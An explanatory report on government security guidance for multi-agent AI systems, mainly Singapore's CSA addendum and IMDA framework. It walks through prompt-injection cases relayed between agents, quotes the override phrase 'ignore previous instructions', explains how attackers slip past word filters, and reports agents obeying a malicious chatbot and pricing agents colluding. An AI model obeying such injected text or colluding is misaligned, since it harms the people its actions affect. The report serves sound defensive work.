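# Government cybersecurity guidance on multi-agent AI systems since 2025

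## What multi-agent systems are and who issues security guidance on them

An AI agent is software in which a language model plans steps and acts through tools to reach a goal. A multi-agent system is two or more AI agents that exchange messages, data or tasks. A company might have one agent that reads incoming invoices, another that checks them against purchase orders, and a third that pays them. Since 2025, government bodies in several countries have published advice, almost none of it binding, on securing AI agents. Part of that advice deals with what can go wrong when agents hand work, data and authority to each other.

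Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) notes in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that there is no consensus on what defines an agent. *Lost in Definition*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank, compares the definitions that large technology and consulting firms use and finds that autonomy is the only feature common to all of them. The firms disagree even about autonomy, since IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots while McKinsey treats them as rudimentary agents. A buyer who asks for "agentic capabilities" may therefore get a chatbot, or a system with more freedom to act than the buyer realises.

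Introducing *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources defines an agent as software that uses a large language model to plan and execute self-directed actions towards goals that people set. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) of the Gradient Institute, who wrote the report for the department, add a practical test, which is whether the software runs in a loop of planning, acting and observing the result. They do not count a program that passes a document through a fixed series of language-model calls as an agent, because it has no such loop.

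### The parts of an agent

The invoice reader has all the parts that IMDA lists. Its language model interprets text and chooses the next step. Its standing instructions set its role and limits, such as never approving a payment. Its memory stores information from earlier steps or invoices. Tools let it act on other systems, for example to open a mailbox or write a database record, and protocols are the standard formats in which it exchanges data with those tools and with other agents. IMDA also counts the safeguards as parts: access controls, automatic checks on behaviour, human approvals, and a log.

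A model receives both its instructions and the material it is working on as text, and it does not reliably tell the two apart. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, in which they hide instructions in content an agent reads so that the agent will follow them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six Five Eyes cyber agencies wrote jointly, gives the example of a phishing email that leads an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

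Least privilege, an old rule of computer security, means giving each agent only the access its task needs. It limits what a successful injection can do but does not prevent one. IMDA separates an agent's action-space (what its tools and permissions allow) from its autonomy (how much it decides for itself), and least privilege restricts the action-space. The rule is harder to apply to a computer-use agent, which operates a screen and browser as a person would, because its one tool gives it almost all the access that person would have.

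### Three ways of joining agents

IMDA describes three simple patterns. In the sequential pattern, each agent's output becomes the next agent's input. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a manufacturer in which one agent forecasts demand, the next orders raw materials, a third schedules the factory and a fourth arranges shipping.

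In a supervised system, an agent called the orchestrator divides a task and assigns the parts to other agents. Given a research question, it might send the literature search to one agent, the summary to another and the test code to a third, then assemble the results. Handing over a task, and sometimes the authority to do it, is called delegation. The agents that receive the parts generally do not see the whole task, so a bad division affects the work of every agent below the orchestrator.

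A swarm has no central controller. Its agents work at the same time and pass the task among themselves as needed. When a piece of infrastructure fails, for instance, agents with different specialities might examine the fault together and exchange hypotheses until they agree on a cause.

Agents can also become connected without anyone designing a system. For example, two employees' assistants may affect each other by editing the same calendar, document or codebase. Reid and colleagues count any such channel as a link. They consulted a selection of companies and concluded that deliberately designed coordination between agents was still rare in mid-2026, with coding tools the main exception. Customer-facing systems that used several agents often ran only one at a time and gave it the full original context, which leaves little room for misunderstanding.

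The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) describes more activity, with agents from different vendors already exchanging work in supply chains, finance and mobile phones. The foundation promotes the protocol those deployments use, and the Gradient Institute spoke to a limited set of firms, so neither account measures how common such systems are. Government agencies probably wrote much of the official advice before most of its readers had a designed multi-agent system to apply it to.

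### What a chain of three agents adds

Suppose a fraudster sends the invoice reader a document with hidden text stating that the supplier's bank details have changed and that the finance director has already approved this payment. The invoice reader copies those claims into its summary. The checking agent then receives them from another agent inside the company, and the payment agent receives an item that has passed a check. Neither has seen the invoice. A filter that inspects only material from outside the company can catch the text only at the first agent.

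The fraudster has also gained authority that the invoice reader never had, because its output can cause the payment agent to move money. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone with few rights gets a program with more rights to act on their behalf. Giving each agent the least privilege it needs does not fully solve this, because the payment agent needs the power to pay. It must also verify who originally asked for the payment and whether that person's authority covers it. A related problem arises when agents create other agents. Reid and colleagues write that a new agent should generally receive a subset of its parent's permissions, and that someone has to govern it until it is shut down.

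Mutual authentication, in which two communicating parties each prove their identity to the other, protects against a different attack, impersonation. If the payment agent and the checking agent verify each other, an outsider without valid credentials cannot pose as either. But agents identify themselves with secret keys or tokens, and anyone who steals one can impersonate the agent. Mutual authentication would not have stopped the false invoice, since every message in that chain came from the genuine agent.

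Shared memory makes the problem last longer. If the reader agent stores the false bank details where all three agents look up suppliers, the payment for the next genuine invoice also goes to the fraudster, even after someone deletes the original message. IMDA warns that agents that share context, memory and intermediate results are also more likely to pass sensitive data to a less secure agent or accidentally write it to a log.

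These failures can happen without an attacker. In the hypothetical manufacturer example from 2025, the forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as 105K, and the procurement agent then places rush orders at premium prices for enough materials to make 105,000 units. The mechanism is plausible. Reid and colleagues argue that an agent typically accepts a flawed figure from another agent as valid, where a human colleague might question it.

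Testing each agent separately can miss failures that arise from how agents interact. IMDA gives the example of a customer-support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly and a revenue-protection agent that blocks refunds above a threshold. Each does its job properly, but they conflict when both are running. A company may also start hundreds of agents from one specification and so repeat one flaw in all of them.

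Sources disagree about how much of this is new. Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute hold that interaction between agents produces kinds of failure that a single agent cannot have. IMDA is more cautious and writes that the extent of any qualitative difference is still being studied. The disagreement is limited, because Reid and colleagues also say that many of the failures they describe spread or amplify single-agent ones, and that established organisational practices still apply, such as not letting the same party initiate and approve a payment.

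Dividing work among agents can improve security. Each agent can have a narrow set of permissions, instead of one agent having all of them, and several agents can vote on an answer, which lets them overrule one that is mistaken. Voting helps less if the agents all use similar models, because they may make the same mistake.

### MCP and A2A

Two protocols carry much of this traffic. One is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to connect to tools and data. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). Anthropic reports in *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) that monthly downloads of MCP's developer kits have passed 400 million.

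In the current version of the Model Context Protocol, dated 28 July 2026, each request is self-contained. In an example from the project (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a call to a search tool includes the tool's name, the search term, and the name and version of the calling application. A server that needs to remember something between calls can issue an identifier, which the model passes back in the next call. The caller supplies the application name itself, so the name doesn't prove that the caller may use the tool. That proof has to come from the protocol's authorisation rules, which Anthropic reports the new version also tightened.

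The Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A) is a standard for communication between agents. Google launched it in April 2025, and it now belongs to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body under the Linux Foundation. Each agent publishes a card that lists its abilities and address in a set format. Another agent can look up the card and delegate a task to it without a person arranging the handover. Version 1.0, released in March 2026, added signed cards, which let an agent reading a card verify the identity behind it. Mutual authentication also requires the agent receiving the task to have proof of who sent it, which signed cards don't provide.

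The protocols' roles overlap. A supervising agent can call another agent as a tool, so a company can run a multi-agent system without A2A. Neither protocol determines whether the text in a properly delivered message is safe to follow.

### Who issues guidance, and with what force

Cybersecurity agencies focus on attacks and defences. They include the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, which wrote an addendum on securing agentic AI, and the six agencies behind the Five Eyes guidance. Governance authorities such as IMDA also cover who is accountable, when a human must approve an action, and what users need to know. Standards institutes, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), write specifications and catalogues of controls, which are specific technical or organisational safeguards. Industry consortia bring companies and practitioners together to write shared threat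 lists and protocols. Government documents often cite one of them, the non-profit security community OWASP. Vendors publish advice for their own products, which they know best, but they also have an interest in how the risks are described. CSIS similarly argues that industry is writing the first draft of what counts as an agent.

Documents published by governments differ in status. The Australian report on multi-agent systems is commissioned research, with a disclaimer that publication does not commit the government to any course of action. Reid and colleagues offer a range of possible controls for each failure and leave the choice to the organisation. IMDA calls its framework a living document and revised it within months, after feedback from more than 60 companies.

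Voluntary advice creates no duty by itself. A standard is also optional at first, but a contract, an auditor or a procurement rule can require it. Law binds organisations whether or not they agree to it. In practice these categories overlap. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), discusses the Five Eyes document alongside US procurement requirements, NIST's standards work, the EU AI Act and China's policy on agents. It tells clients that compliance expectations will rise and that they should build defensible records of how they reduced risk. On that reading, an organisation that ignores voluntary advice may later have to explain why.

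### Five questions for every document

For an organisation that runs several agents, whether a document's contents are usable matters more from day to day than its legal status. Five questions help assess how usable a document is.

1. Does it name threats that arise between agents? Prompt injection against a single chatbot does not count. An injected instruction that one agent relays to another does.

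2. Does it give controls for them? A document can describe cascading failure, an error or compromise in one agent that spreads to others, and then recommend only general measures such as monitoring.

3. Are those controls detailed enough to implement? "Authenticate agents" is a control, but an engineer still has to know which credential to use, who issues it, how long it lasts and what the receiving agent should do when the check fails.

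4. Does it explain how to test them? Since tests of single agents miss failures of interaction, a useful answer involves the connected system. Reid and colleagues suggest working in stages, from simulation towards live use, so that exposure to harm grows only as evidence accumulates.

5. Does it cover agents that another organisation runs? A company can inspect and restrict its own agents. It can bind a partner's agent through a contract or a platform's terms, and it may have no agreement at all with an agent on the open web. The protocols do not close this gap: the Agentic AI Foundation notes that A2A does not describe what a vendor's agent calls inside its own process. Australia's advice for connections to anonymous parties, in the National AI Centre's *When AI agents interact*, is to assume that one's own agent might be attacked or manipulated, and to limit what it can access inside the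 organisation.

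## The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's addendum on securing agentic AI

In October 2024, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore published its *Guidelines on Securing AI Systems*, which set out security principles for the whole life of an AI system, and a *Companion Guide* of practical measures. The agency's *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) is an addendum that extends both documents to AI agents. It is written for system owners, the people in an organisation who are responsible for a particular system.

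Josephine Teo, the minister in charge of cybersecurity, announced the draft at Singapore International Cyber Week on 22 October 2025. The agency invited public comment in its launch announcement (2025) and took responses until 31 December. It released version 1.0 on 17 June 2026.

The addendum is voluntary and does not cover AI safety, meaning harm from AI systems that behave badly without anyone attacking them. If a forecasting agent triggers a huge order for materials because it misread a chart, that is a safety problem, but if the chart was forged, it is a security problem. In practice, some security controls address both kinds of problem. For example, a limit on how often agents may call each other will stop a runaway loop whether an attacker or a bug started it.

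The agency also wrote a discussion paper with the AI research organisation FAR.AI under the same main title as the addendum, *Securing Agentic AI*. The paper explains why conventional security controls are necessary but not sufficient for agents, and identifies open problems that need investment. The addendum gives system owners more practical guidance for the meantime, and most of its recommendations for communication between agents are conventional.

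### From the draft to version 1.0

The American Chamber of Commerce in Singapore (AmChamSG), which represents nearly 650 companies, sent its comments the day before the consultation closed. In its *Response to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) Public Consultation* (2025), the chamber welcomed the explicit statement that the addendum is an informational supplement and not a mandatory implementation document. Its most detailed questions concerned taint tracing, which means following untrusted data through a system and treating everything it reaches as untrusted. The chamber asked how companies should detect tainted data and trace it over the life of a system without building expensive new tools, and how important this work was compared with other controls.

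Version 1.0 adds text on detecting tainted flows and a reference to ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, which the chamber had requested as a benchmark. Other respondents may have asked for the same things, so the chamber's letter may not be the reason the text changed. The text on tainted flows matters more for multi-agent systems than the reference to ISO 42001. The standard can help a company decide who is responsible for an agent and how to document its risks, but it has no technical rules for messages between agents.

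The chamber also asked what counts as "adequate" human oversight when a decision is irreversible, and how people can oversee agents that act faster than a person can read. It suggested regular penetration tests, in which hired testers try to break into a system, especially after version changes. It did not ask about delegation between agents, limits on their interactions or the use of several agents to check a decision, although the addendum is vague on some of these points. Perhaps few of its members had systems that raised such questions, which would fit the Gradient Institute's finding that designed coordination between agents was still rare in mid-2026.

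The security company CrowdStrike also responded. Its *Request for Comment Response* (2025) strongly supported the draft and especially praised its focus on agents' capabilities. CrowdStrike is listed among the partners in version 1.0 but not in the draft.

### How the method works

Under this method, a system owner determines how autonomous the system is, maps its workflow, traces untrusted data through the map, and then selects controls based on the system's components and capabilities.

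The agency grades autonomy from level 0 to level 3. A scale from the chipmaker NVIDIA uses the same numbers and illustrates the range. At NVIDIA's level 0, a request leads to one call to a model. At level 1, the system makes several calls in a fixed order. At level 2, a model can choose between options at points the designer has set. At level 3, it can freely decide what to do next and revise its plan.

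Autonomy matters for security because the more autonomous a system is, the less of its behaviour its owner can examine in advance. If four agents always run in the same order, there is one path to check. If an orchestrator can pick any of the four at each of six steps, there are 4,096 possible paths. If the number of steps is unlimited, nobody can list all the paths. The owner of a highly autonomous system doesn't know in what order its agents, tools and data stores will connect, and therefore has to map which connections are possible.

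The agency recommends mapping workflows to find where an attacker could exploit a weakness. A useful map of a multi-agent system should show what each agent reads, what it can change, which agents it can contact and what it stores in memory for later.

Taint tracing is an older idea from software security. The Perl programming language has a "taint mode" that marks data from outside a program and refuses to use it in certain risky operations until the program has checked it. This tracking is fairly precise in ordinary software because a programmer can see which variable each value came from. A language model mixes everything it reads into one output, and no dependable method can tell which sentence of the input influenced which part of the answer, so the safe rule is to treat the whole output as tainted if any of the input was.

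Nearly everything in a multi-agent system soon counts as tainted if that rule is applied strictly, because most useful agents read something from outside. Owners then have to focus on where tainted data can influence a serious action. This is why AmChamSG asked for guidance on defining trust and criticality, which it expected to vary with a company's size and industry.

The chamber proposed that companies could use their existing data classification schemes to help draw these boundaries. This would save work, but the labels could mislead companies because most schemes rank data by how secret it is, and taint depends on who could have written it. A customer's bank statement, for example, is confidential and needs strong protection against disclosure, but an agent should not trust its contents because a stranger uploaded it. Companies that reuse their labels would need to add a second one for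 origin.

### Working through client onboarding

The agency illustrates its method with coding assistants, automated fraud detection and automated client onboarding (checking and accepting new customers). A simplified example of a bank's onboarding system, with four agents and illustrative details, shows how the steps apply.

| Agent | What it reads | What it can do | Where taint comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
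| Document agent | The applicant's uploaded files | Write details to the case file | The uploads |
| Screening agent | Case file, sanctions lists, news articles | Add findings to the case file | The case file and the news articles |
| Risk agent | Case file | Set a risk rating | The case file |
| Account agent | Case file and risk rating | Open an account and set its limits | The case file and the rating |

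If these agents always run in this order, the system has little autonomy. It has more if an orchestrator can decide to request another document or skip an extended check. An attacker can then target those decisions, because a forged document might change which checks run as well as their results.

Suppose an applicant uploads a bank statement with hidden text stating that the bank's compliance team has already cleared them. The document agent copies the claim into the case file. The screening agent reads it and searches less thoroughly, the risk agent assigns a low rating, and the account agent opens an account with high limits. On the map, the taint runs from the upload through all four agents to a consequential action, the opening of the account.

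The map also shows a second source of taint. The screening agent reads news articles, and an applicant could publish a web page for it to find. A bank that inspected only uploaded documents would miss that page. Tainted content from both sources ends up in the case file, and the risk agent can't tell which source a statement came from unless the file records it.

The owner can now look for places to break the path. The system could require the document agent to return a date of birth as a date and an identity number as a fixed number of digits. An attacker cannot fit an instruction into a date but can still supply a false date, so the bank needs to check it against an independent source, such as a government registry. A free-text field such as "source of funds" is harder to secure because it can hold both false information and an instruction.

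A person could approve accounts before they open, but an approver who sees only the risk agent's summary is also reading tainted text. The approver needs the original document, a record of which agent added each claim, and a list of any checks the system skipped.

The false clearance can outlast the task if it stays in the customer's record, like the stored bank details in the invoice fraud. The trace therefore has to include memory, and the record has to show where its contents came from for as long as agents may read it.

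The owner chooses controls only after that. The case file is a memory component, so it needs rules on who may write to it and how to keep track of where entries came from. The ability to open accounts is a capability, so it needs stricter permission checks and perhaps human approval. This is a sensible way to set priorities because the document agent, which is the most exposed to attackers, needs different protection from the account agent, which can do the most damage.

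### Permissions and delegation

The 2024 guidelines follow the stages of a system's life. The addendum's most important controls for interacting agents have numbers beginning with 2 and 3, which correspond to the development and deployment stages.

Control 2.6 calls for a permission check on every request to each agent. Older systems often check a user or program only once, when it connects, and trust it until it disconnects. With a check on each request, the account agent would refuse the document agent's request to open an account, even though both run inside the bank. If the bank withdrew an agent's rights partway through a case, the change would take effect at the next request.

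The check can establish that the sender is authorized to make this kind of request, but not that the request is justified. In the onboarding attack, the risk agent is authorized to send a low rating, but it sends one because of text that an applicant wrote. A stronger check would also consider which applicant the request concerns and whether the earlier steps took place. For instance, the account agent could require a screening result from the sanctions service itself instead of relying on a sentence in the case file.

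Under control 2.7, agents may not delegate privileges to each other unless a predefined workflow authorises it. Suppose the screening agent cannot open an old customer record and requests the orchestrator's access. The request fails unless the designers wrote that situation into the workflow. This leaves the decision to the designers rather than the agents, which an attacker may be able to manipulate. The control is probably the most useful of the inter-agent controls, since an engineer can implement it as a list of permitted transfers and block all others.

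The control works better for systems whose designers can specify in advance which agent needs which rights, as a bank can for its onboarding agents. Designers of swarms often cannot do this, so they must either restrict the swarm to foreseen transfers or authorise transfers so broadly that the control loses its effect. A workflow that lets the orchestrator "delegate privileges as required" would satisfy the control's wording. The control would be stronger if it required each entry to identify the agent receiving the privilege, the action the privilege allows and when it expires.

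Control 2.7 also restricts the transfer of privileges, but an attacker may not need a transfer. In the onboarding attack, as in the earlier invoice fraud, the last agent in the chain already has the privileges it uses. A bank could enforce control 2.7 perfectly and still open the account, so it also needs rules about what evidence each agent must have before using its own privileges.

### Limits on interactions

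Control 3.1 caps the number of agent interactions per task. Without a cap, two agents could return a disputed document to each other indefinitely, running up costs and delaying other customers. An attacker could also cause this loop deliberately. A cap also limits how many times a compromised agent can try to manipulate another agent.

The agency understandably does not give numerical limits, since no single figure would suit both a bank's onboarding system and a coding assistant. Owners still have to choose a limit. They could measure how many messages normal cases need, set the limit somewhat above the longest legitimate cases, and revise it when the system changes. At a bank, a limit that is too low would interrupt honest customers with complicated finances.

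The owner must also decide whether to limit messages per agent or across the whole task. If each agent may contact ten others, three rounds of delegation can produce 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 messages, even though every agent stays within its limit. A cap on the whole task needs a shared counter that includes every delegation, and agents must not be able to reset it by calling part of the work a new task.

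How the system responds when it reaches the limit matters just as much. It could pause the application and send it to a person, or continue with whatever information it has. If it continues, an attacker could avoid a check by exhausting the allowance before the screening agent finishes. A cap also does little against an attack that works the first time, since a single message can open an account.

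### Authentication, segmentation and consensus

Control 3.4 lists several measures for communication between agents, starting with authentication between agents. The agency adds message authentication "if needed", a separate protection in which the sender attaches a value computed from the message and a secret key. If someone alters the message on the way, the value no longer matches.

The phrase "if needed" leaves the owner to decide when message authentication is necessary. An encrypted connection protects messages sent directly between two agents, but it doesn't stop a third agent that relays them from changing them. If the risk agent sends its rating to the account agent through an orchestrator, a compromised orchestrator could change "high" to "low". The account agent would correctly authenticate the orchestrator but still receive a false rating. Message authentication would expose the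 change, provided the orchestrator does not hold the key. The protected message must also include the case number and time, or the orchestrator could reuse a genuine "low" rating from another application. A clearer rule would require message authentication whenever an intermediary handles a message that can lead to a serious action.

Segmentation means dividing a system so that each part can reach only what it needs. The bank could place the document agent on a part of its network with no connection to the account system. An attacker who took over the document agent could not then reach the account system directly, but could still send false information along the permitted route through the case file. Segmentation and taint tracing therefore have to use the same map.

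In a consensus check, several agents must agree before the system acts. If each of three agents is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. But three risk agents that read the same forged case file are not independent, and one hidden instruction may mislead all three. To get an independent check, the bank would have to give one of them different evidence, such as data taken directly from a registry.

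The addendum has no rule for when consensus is required. To apply the control, an owner must also decide how many agents have to agree and what happens when they don't. Requiring agreement for every message would be slow and expensive. An owner could reasonably require it only for actions that are hard to reverse, such as releasing money, and send disagreements to a person.

The last measure, logging, lets investigators reconstruct an attack. A log of the account agent's actions alone would show only that it opened an account after receiving a low rating. To find the forged statement, investigators would need a common case number across all the agents' logs, the messages themselves, and the source of each claim. Such logs contain a lot of personal data. AmChamSG asked the agency for more practical advice on personal information in agent systems, and suggested aligning it with existing cybersecurity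 certifications instead of creating new requirements.

### Annex C and messages between agents

Annex C contains a table of threats to A2A, which draws on an analysis by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The addendum's wider list of threats similarly draws on OWASP's. The table is useful because it covers attacks on the exchange between agents, whereas general advice about AI security tends to concentrate on the model. It is also the part of the addendum most relevant to a company whose agents work with those of a supplier or customer. The company cannot trace what the other agent has read, so the cautious approach is to treat everything that agent sends as tainted, even when its identity is genuine.

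The addendum's weakest advice concerns messages that contain injected instructions. As one defence, the agency suggests filtering them for suspicious words. A filter might block or flag any message that contains a phrase such as "ignore previous instructions".

Attackers can easily get around this filter. They can use other words, write in another language, encode the text or split an instruction between two messages. They can also test many versions and use one that passes. Multi-agent systems give them another way through, because agents rewrite what they read. A document agent might translate or decode a harmless-looking passage and produce the forbidden phrase after the filter has run. Filtering again at every agent would catch the phrase in that case, but it still wouldn't catch an instruction worded in a new way.

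More fundamentally, a harmful message need not look like an instruction. "Compliance completed the extended check on 3 March" is an ordinary sentence in a bank's case file. It is dangerous only if it is false and another agent acts on it. A filter strict enough to catch it would also block genuine reports of completed checks. Word filters can still stop crude attacks with little effort and alert staff to attempts, so they are worth having as an extra, but an owner should not give an agent more power because a filter is in place.

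The addendum also advises separating data from control flow, the sequence of decisions about what a program does next. This is much stronger advice because it does not depend on recognising an attack. Web developers faced a similar problem with SQL injection, in which attackers typed database commands into forms. Blocking suspicious words proved unreliable. Developers got better results by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that it treated the text as a value whatever it contained.

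In the onboarding system, ordinary code could fix the order of steps before any agent opens the applicant's files. The document agent would have no tools and could return only a name, a date of birth and an identity number. The code would then call the screening agent every time, even if the bank statement contained a paragraph claiming screening was complete. The attacker could still influence the values in the case file but could not remove a step.

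Several gaps remain. The values may still be false. If the designer's code allows a shorter check for certain kinds of document, a forged document can trigger that check, so data still influences control. When a later agent receives free text, such as an explanation of the applicant's income, its model may follow instructions in that text. The separation therefore has to hold at every agent on the path. An owner can find where it fails by checking the taint map for decisions that depend on tainted text.

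Separating data from control also makes an agent less flexible. An email agent is useful partly because it can read a request and decide what to do, so outside text is meant to affect its actions. The designer can limit the agent to a short list of permitted actions and require approval for the serious ones, but cannot keep data and control fully separate. This happens more often in more autonomous systems, so their security depends more on permissions and human approval.

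The agency gives much less attention to collaboration failures than to injection, and its remedy for them is one line long. These failures occur when agents work badly together, for instance when two wait for each other or each assumes the other has done a check. An engineer would need to know how long an agent should wait, which one decides when two disagree, and how to undo half-finished work. In the onboarding system, the bank might let an application lapse if screening does not finish within a set time, and never treat a missing result as a pass. Attackers can also exploit these failures by delaying one agent until another goes ahead without it, so the exclusion of AI safety does not fully explain why the advice is so brief.

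## Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* discusses collaboration failures at greater length than the addendum does, and it covers harm from agents whether or not anyone has attacked them. Josephine Teo announced the framework at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. According to her ministry's press release, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), it was the first in the world to include a comprehensive guide for companies on deploying agents responsibly. Companies need not follow it, but they remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes.

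The advice has four parts, which IMDA calls dimensions. For example, a retailer might have a support agent that offers refunds and a revenue-protection agent that blocks large ones. The retailer would first assess the risks and limit what each agent can do, such as by capping refunds. Second, it would make people accountable by naming who is responsible for the agents and deciding which refunds need human approval. Third, it would set up technical controls and test and monitor the agents. Finally, it would tell customers that they are dealing with an agent and whom to contact if something goes wrong, and train the staff who work with the agent.

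Accountability needs particular care when several agents share a task. In one of the framework's company examples, three agents at the professional services firm PwC Singapore draft sections of internal reports. A single "use case owner" is accountable for responsible use of the whole application, while other teams advise on risk, build the system and review the drafts. If a company gave each agent its own owner, it might leave nobody responsible for what the agents pass to each other.

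### From version 1.0 to version 1.5

In January, version 1.0 of IMDA's framework already described two risks of interacting agents. One was a cascade, in which one agent invents an inventory figure and other agents then order too much or too little stock. The other was unpredictable outcomes, for example when factory agents favour one machine and cause a bottleneck elsewhere. The framework recommended testing agents together and logging their interactions, but none of its sample controls were for multi-agent systems.

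After feedback from companies, IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May 2026. The new version has a longer section on systemic and multi-agent risks, a short set of controls for interactions between agents, new advice on managing changes, and stricter advice on identity. It also makes system complexity a separate factor in risk assessment, so a company should expect less predictable behaviour from several agents that hand work to each other than from one agent following a fixed sequence.

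An update on 5 June added an example from the pharmaceutical company MSD. Many of MSD's software suppliers now build agents into their products. Each supplier may have tested its agent on its own platform, but probably not on other suppliers' platforms, so by default MSD confines each agent to the platform it came with. This is the framework's most concrete advice on agents provided by another company. The restriction makes the agents less useful, since an agent in a sales platform could not fetch a contract from a separate document system without an exception.

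Version 1.5 appears to be the latest version as of early December 2026. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) still treated it as current on 30 July. More changes are likely. The ministry's position in October was that existing guidelines apply to agents while the government reviews its safeguards (Tan, 2026, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*).

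### The multi-agent risks that IMDA names

Agent sprawl is the uncontrolled spread of agents that nobody manages centrally. IMDA warns that an organisation may lose track of where its agents came from, and that older and newer agents may not communicate well. Sprawl is also a security problem. If a team forgets an agent after its project ends, the agent may keep its access to a customer database, and an attacker who finds its credentials can use that access.

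Miscoordination occurs when agents working on the same task interpret the user's intent differently. For instance, if two agents are asked to clean up a customer list, one might merge duplicate entries while the other deletes everyone who has not bought anything this year. In a conflict, the agents' goals are incompatible, as with the retailer's two agents.

Collusion means that agents behave as if they had coordinated, even though nobody told them to. IMDA's example is pricing agents at different companies that observe each other's prices and settle on higher ones. If two shops each sell 100 units a day at $10, and each unit costs them $6, each shop earns $400 a day. If one shop's agent cuts its price to $9 and sells 150 units, that shop earns $450. But if the other shop's agent matches the cut the next morning, both shops return to selling 100 units and earn only $300. After a few rounds,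 an agent can learn that cutting prices lowers its profit in the long run. IMDA notes that researchers have studied this behaviour in pricing algorithms and are now studying it in agents based on language models.

The last risk is emergent behaviour, which comes from combining agents and cannot be predicted by testing each one alone. The number of possible outcomes grows exponentially with the number of agents. If six agents can each respond to a case in three ways, testing them separately covers 18 responses, but the whole system has 729 combinations. Most of these will be harmless, but a company cannot know in advance which are harmful.

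IMDA leaves open whether these are new kinds of risk, which seems right because some are more familiar than others. Companies have dealt with forgotten user accounts for decades, so agent sprawl mostly calls for familiar practices on a larger scale. Emergent behaviour is more likely to be a new kind of risk, because it limits how much a company can learn from testing one agent at a time.

### Identity and permissions

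In January, IMDA recommended that each agent have a unique identity, which "may need to be tied" to someone accountable. Section 2.1.2 of version 1.5 gives firmer advice. An agent's identity should be cryptographically verifiable, meaning the agent can prove it with a secret key instead of just stating a name. The organisation should tie the identity to a supervising agent, a human user or a department, and record whether the agent is acting independently or for a particular person. A central system should issue all identities and track the permissions attached to them.

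Tying one agent to another only partly establishes accountability, because an agent cannot be held accountable the way a person can. If an orchestrator creates a sub-agent that creates another, the record has to lead back to a person or department. Otherwise an investigator will know which agent caused the damage but not who should have prevented it.

IMDA also advises that permissions be narrow, limited in time and non-transferable by default, with a defined way to request more. A person should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have. Under these rules, an orchestrator with access to all customer records should not pass that access to a sub-agent that summarises complaints. The sub-agent needs its own, narrower permission, perhaps to read this month's complaints for the next hour. IMDA does not explain how a sub-agent should obtain this permission while the system is running,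 but the Cyber Security Agency partly addresses this by requiring a predefined workflow to authorise any delegation of privileges.

The framework acknowledges that most current identity systems assume one individual with fixed permissions and work poorly for agents that serve several people or create sub-agents. For example, a human resources manager and a team leader might share an assistant, but only the manager is allowed to see salaries. The assistant should apply the permissions of whoever is asking. It must also avoid giving the team leader information retained from the manager's session.

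A test at the property company City Developments Limited shows how to look for such leaks. The consultancy Knovel used seven user accounts and four business domains, which gave 28 combinations to check. Testers logged in with restricted accounts and asked increasingly indirect questions about other domains, for example using a property account to ask about a hotel's revenue. They then compared the answers with those that authorised users received. They also supplied partly correct system instructions to see whether the system would fill in the rest. The test concerned boundaries between users, but a company could check boundaries between agents in much the same way.

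A company's central register does not cover agents from outside the company. In November 2026, Tin Pei Ling, a member of parliament, raised a motion on national digital identity infrastructure. The government replied that it was working with industry, regulators and international partners on safeguards and standards for agents (AsiaOne, *Who answers for AI agents?*, 2026).

### Testing, changes and monitoring

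Section 2.3 of the framework covers technical controls. IMDA generally prefers limits that ordinary software enforces over instructions that a model may ignore. For interactions between agents, it suggests using structured messages instead of free text and limiting access to shared memory. For example, the support agent could send an order number and an amount, and the refund system could reject any amount above the limit.

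IMDA recommends testing agents individually and together. Joint tests should look for competitive behaviour and for how an attacker's compromise of one agent affects the others. Testers could simulate a compromise by replacing one agent's output with hostile text and tracking how the other agents respond. IMDA also recommends testing under realistic conditions and repeating each test many times, because agents can respond differently to the same input. It doesn't specify how many times. If a failure occurs once in 100 runs on average, testers have about a 60% chance of missing it in 50 runs and about a 5% chance in 300.

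The framework describes a trial in which one AI system misled another. Google and three Singapore government bodies tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, including one that checked the safety of other companies' chatbots. In one scenario, a malicious chatbot put harmful instructions in its replies, and the agent sometimes followed them by opening arbitrary web addresses. IMDA does not report how often the attack succeeded.

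IMDA added more detailed help with testing on 14 October 2026, when it launched the *Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems for Safety and Reliability*. The kit's four steps include identifying risks and designing tests (Telecompaper, *Singapore launches AI testing framework and cyber resilience taskforce*). It covers the tools agents use, the data they access and the decisions they make (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*). IMDA also announced an accreditation scheme for AI testing firms that day (AsiaOne, 2026, *No single safeguard is sufficient*). Accreditation could help companies that lack the skills to test a whole system themselves.

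Version 1.5 adds change management, which is meant to stop a small modification to one agent from causing larger problems elsewhere. IMDA says organisations should decide in advance what triggers a review, such as a new model, a changed tool, worse performance or a new regulation. It suggests a light review for minor changes, a full review for material changes such as a model update, and an immediate new risk assessment for changes that affect high-stakes decisions.

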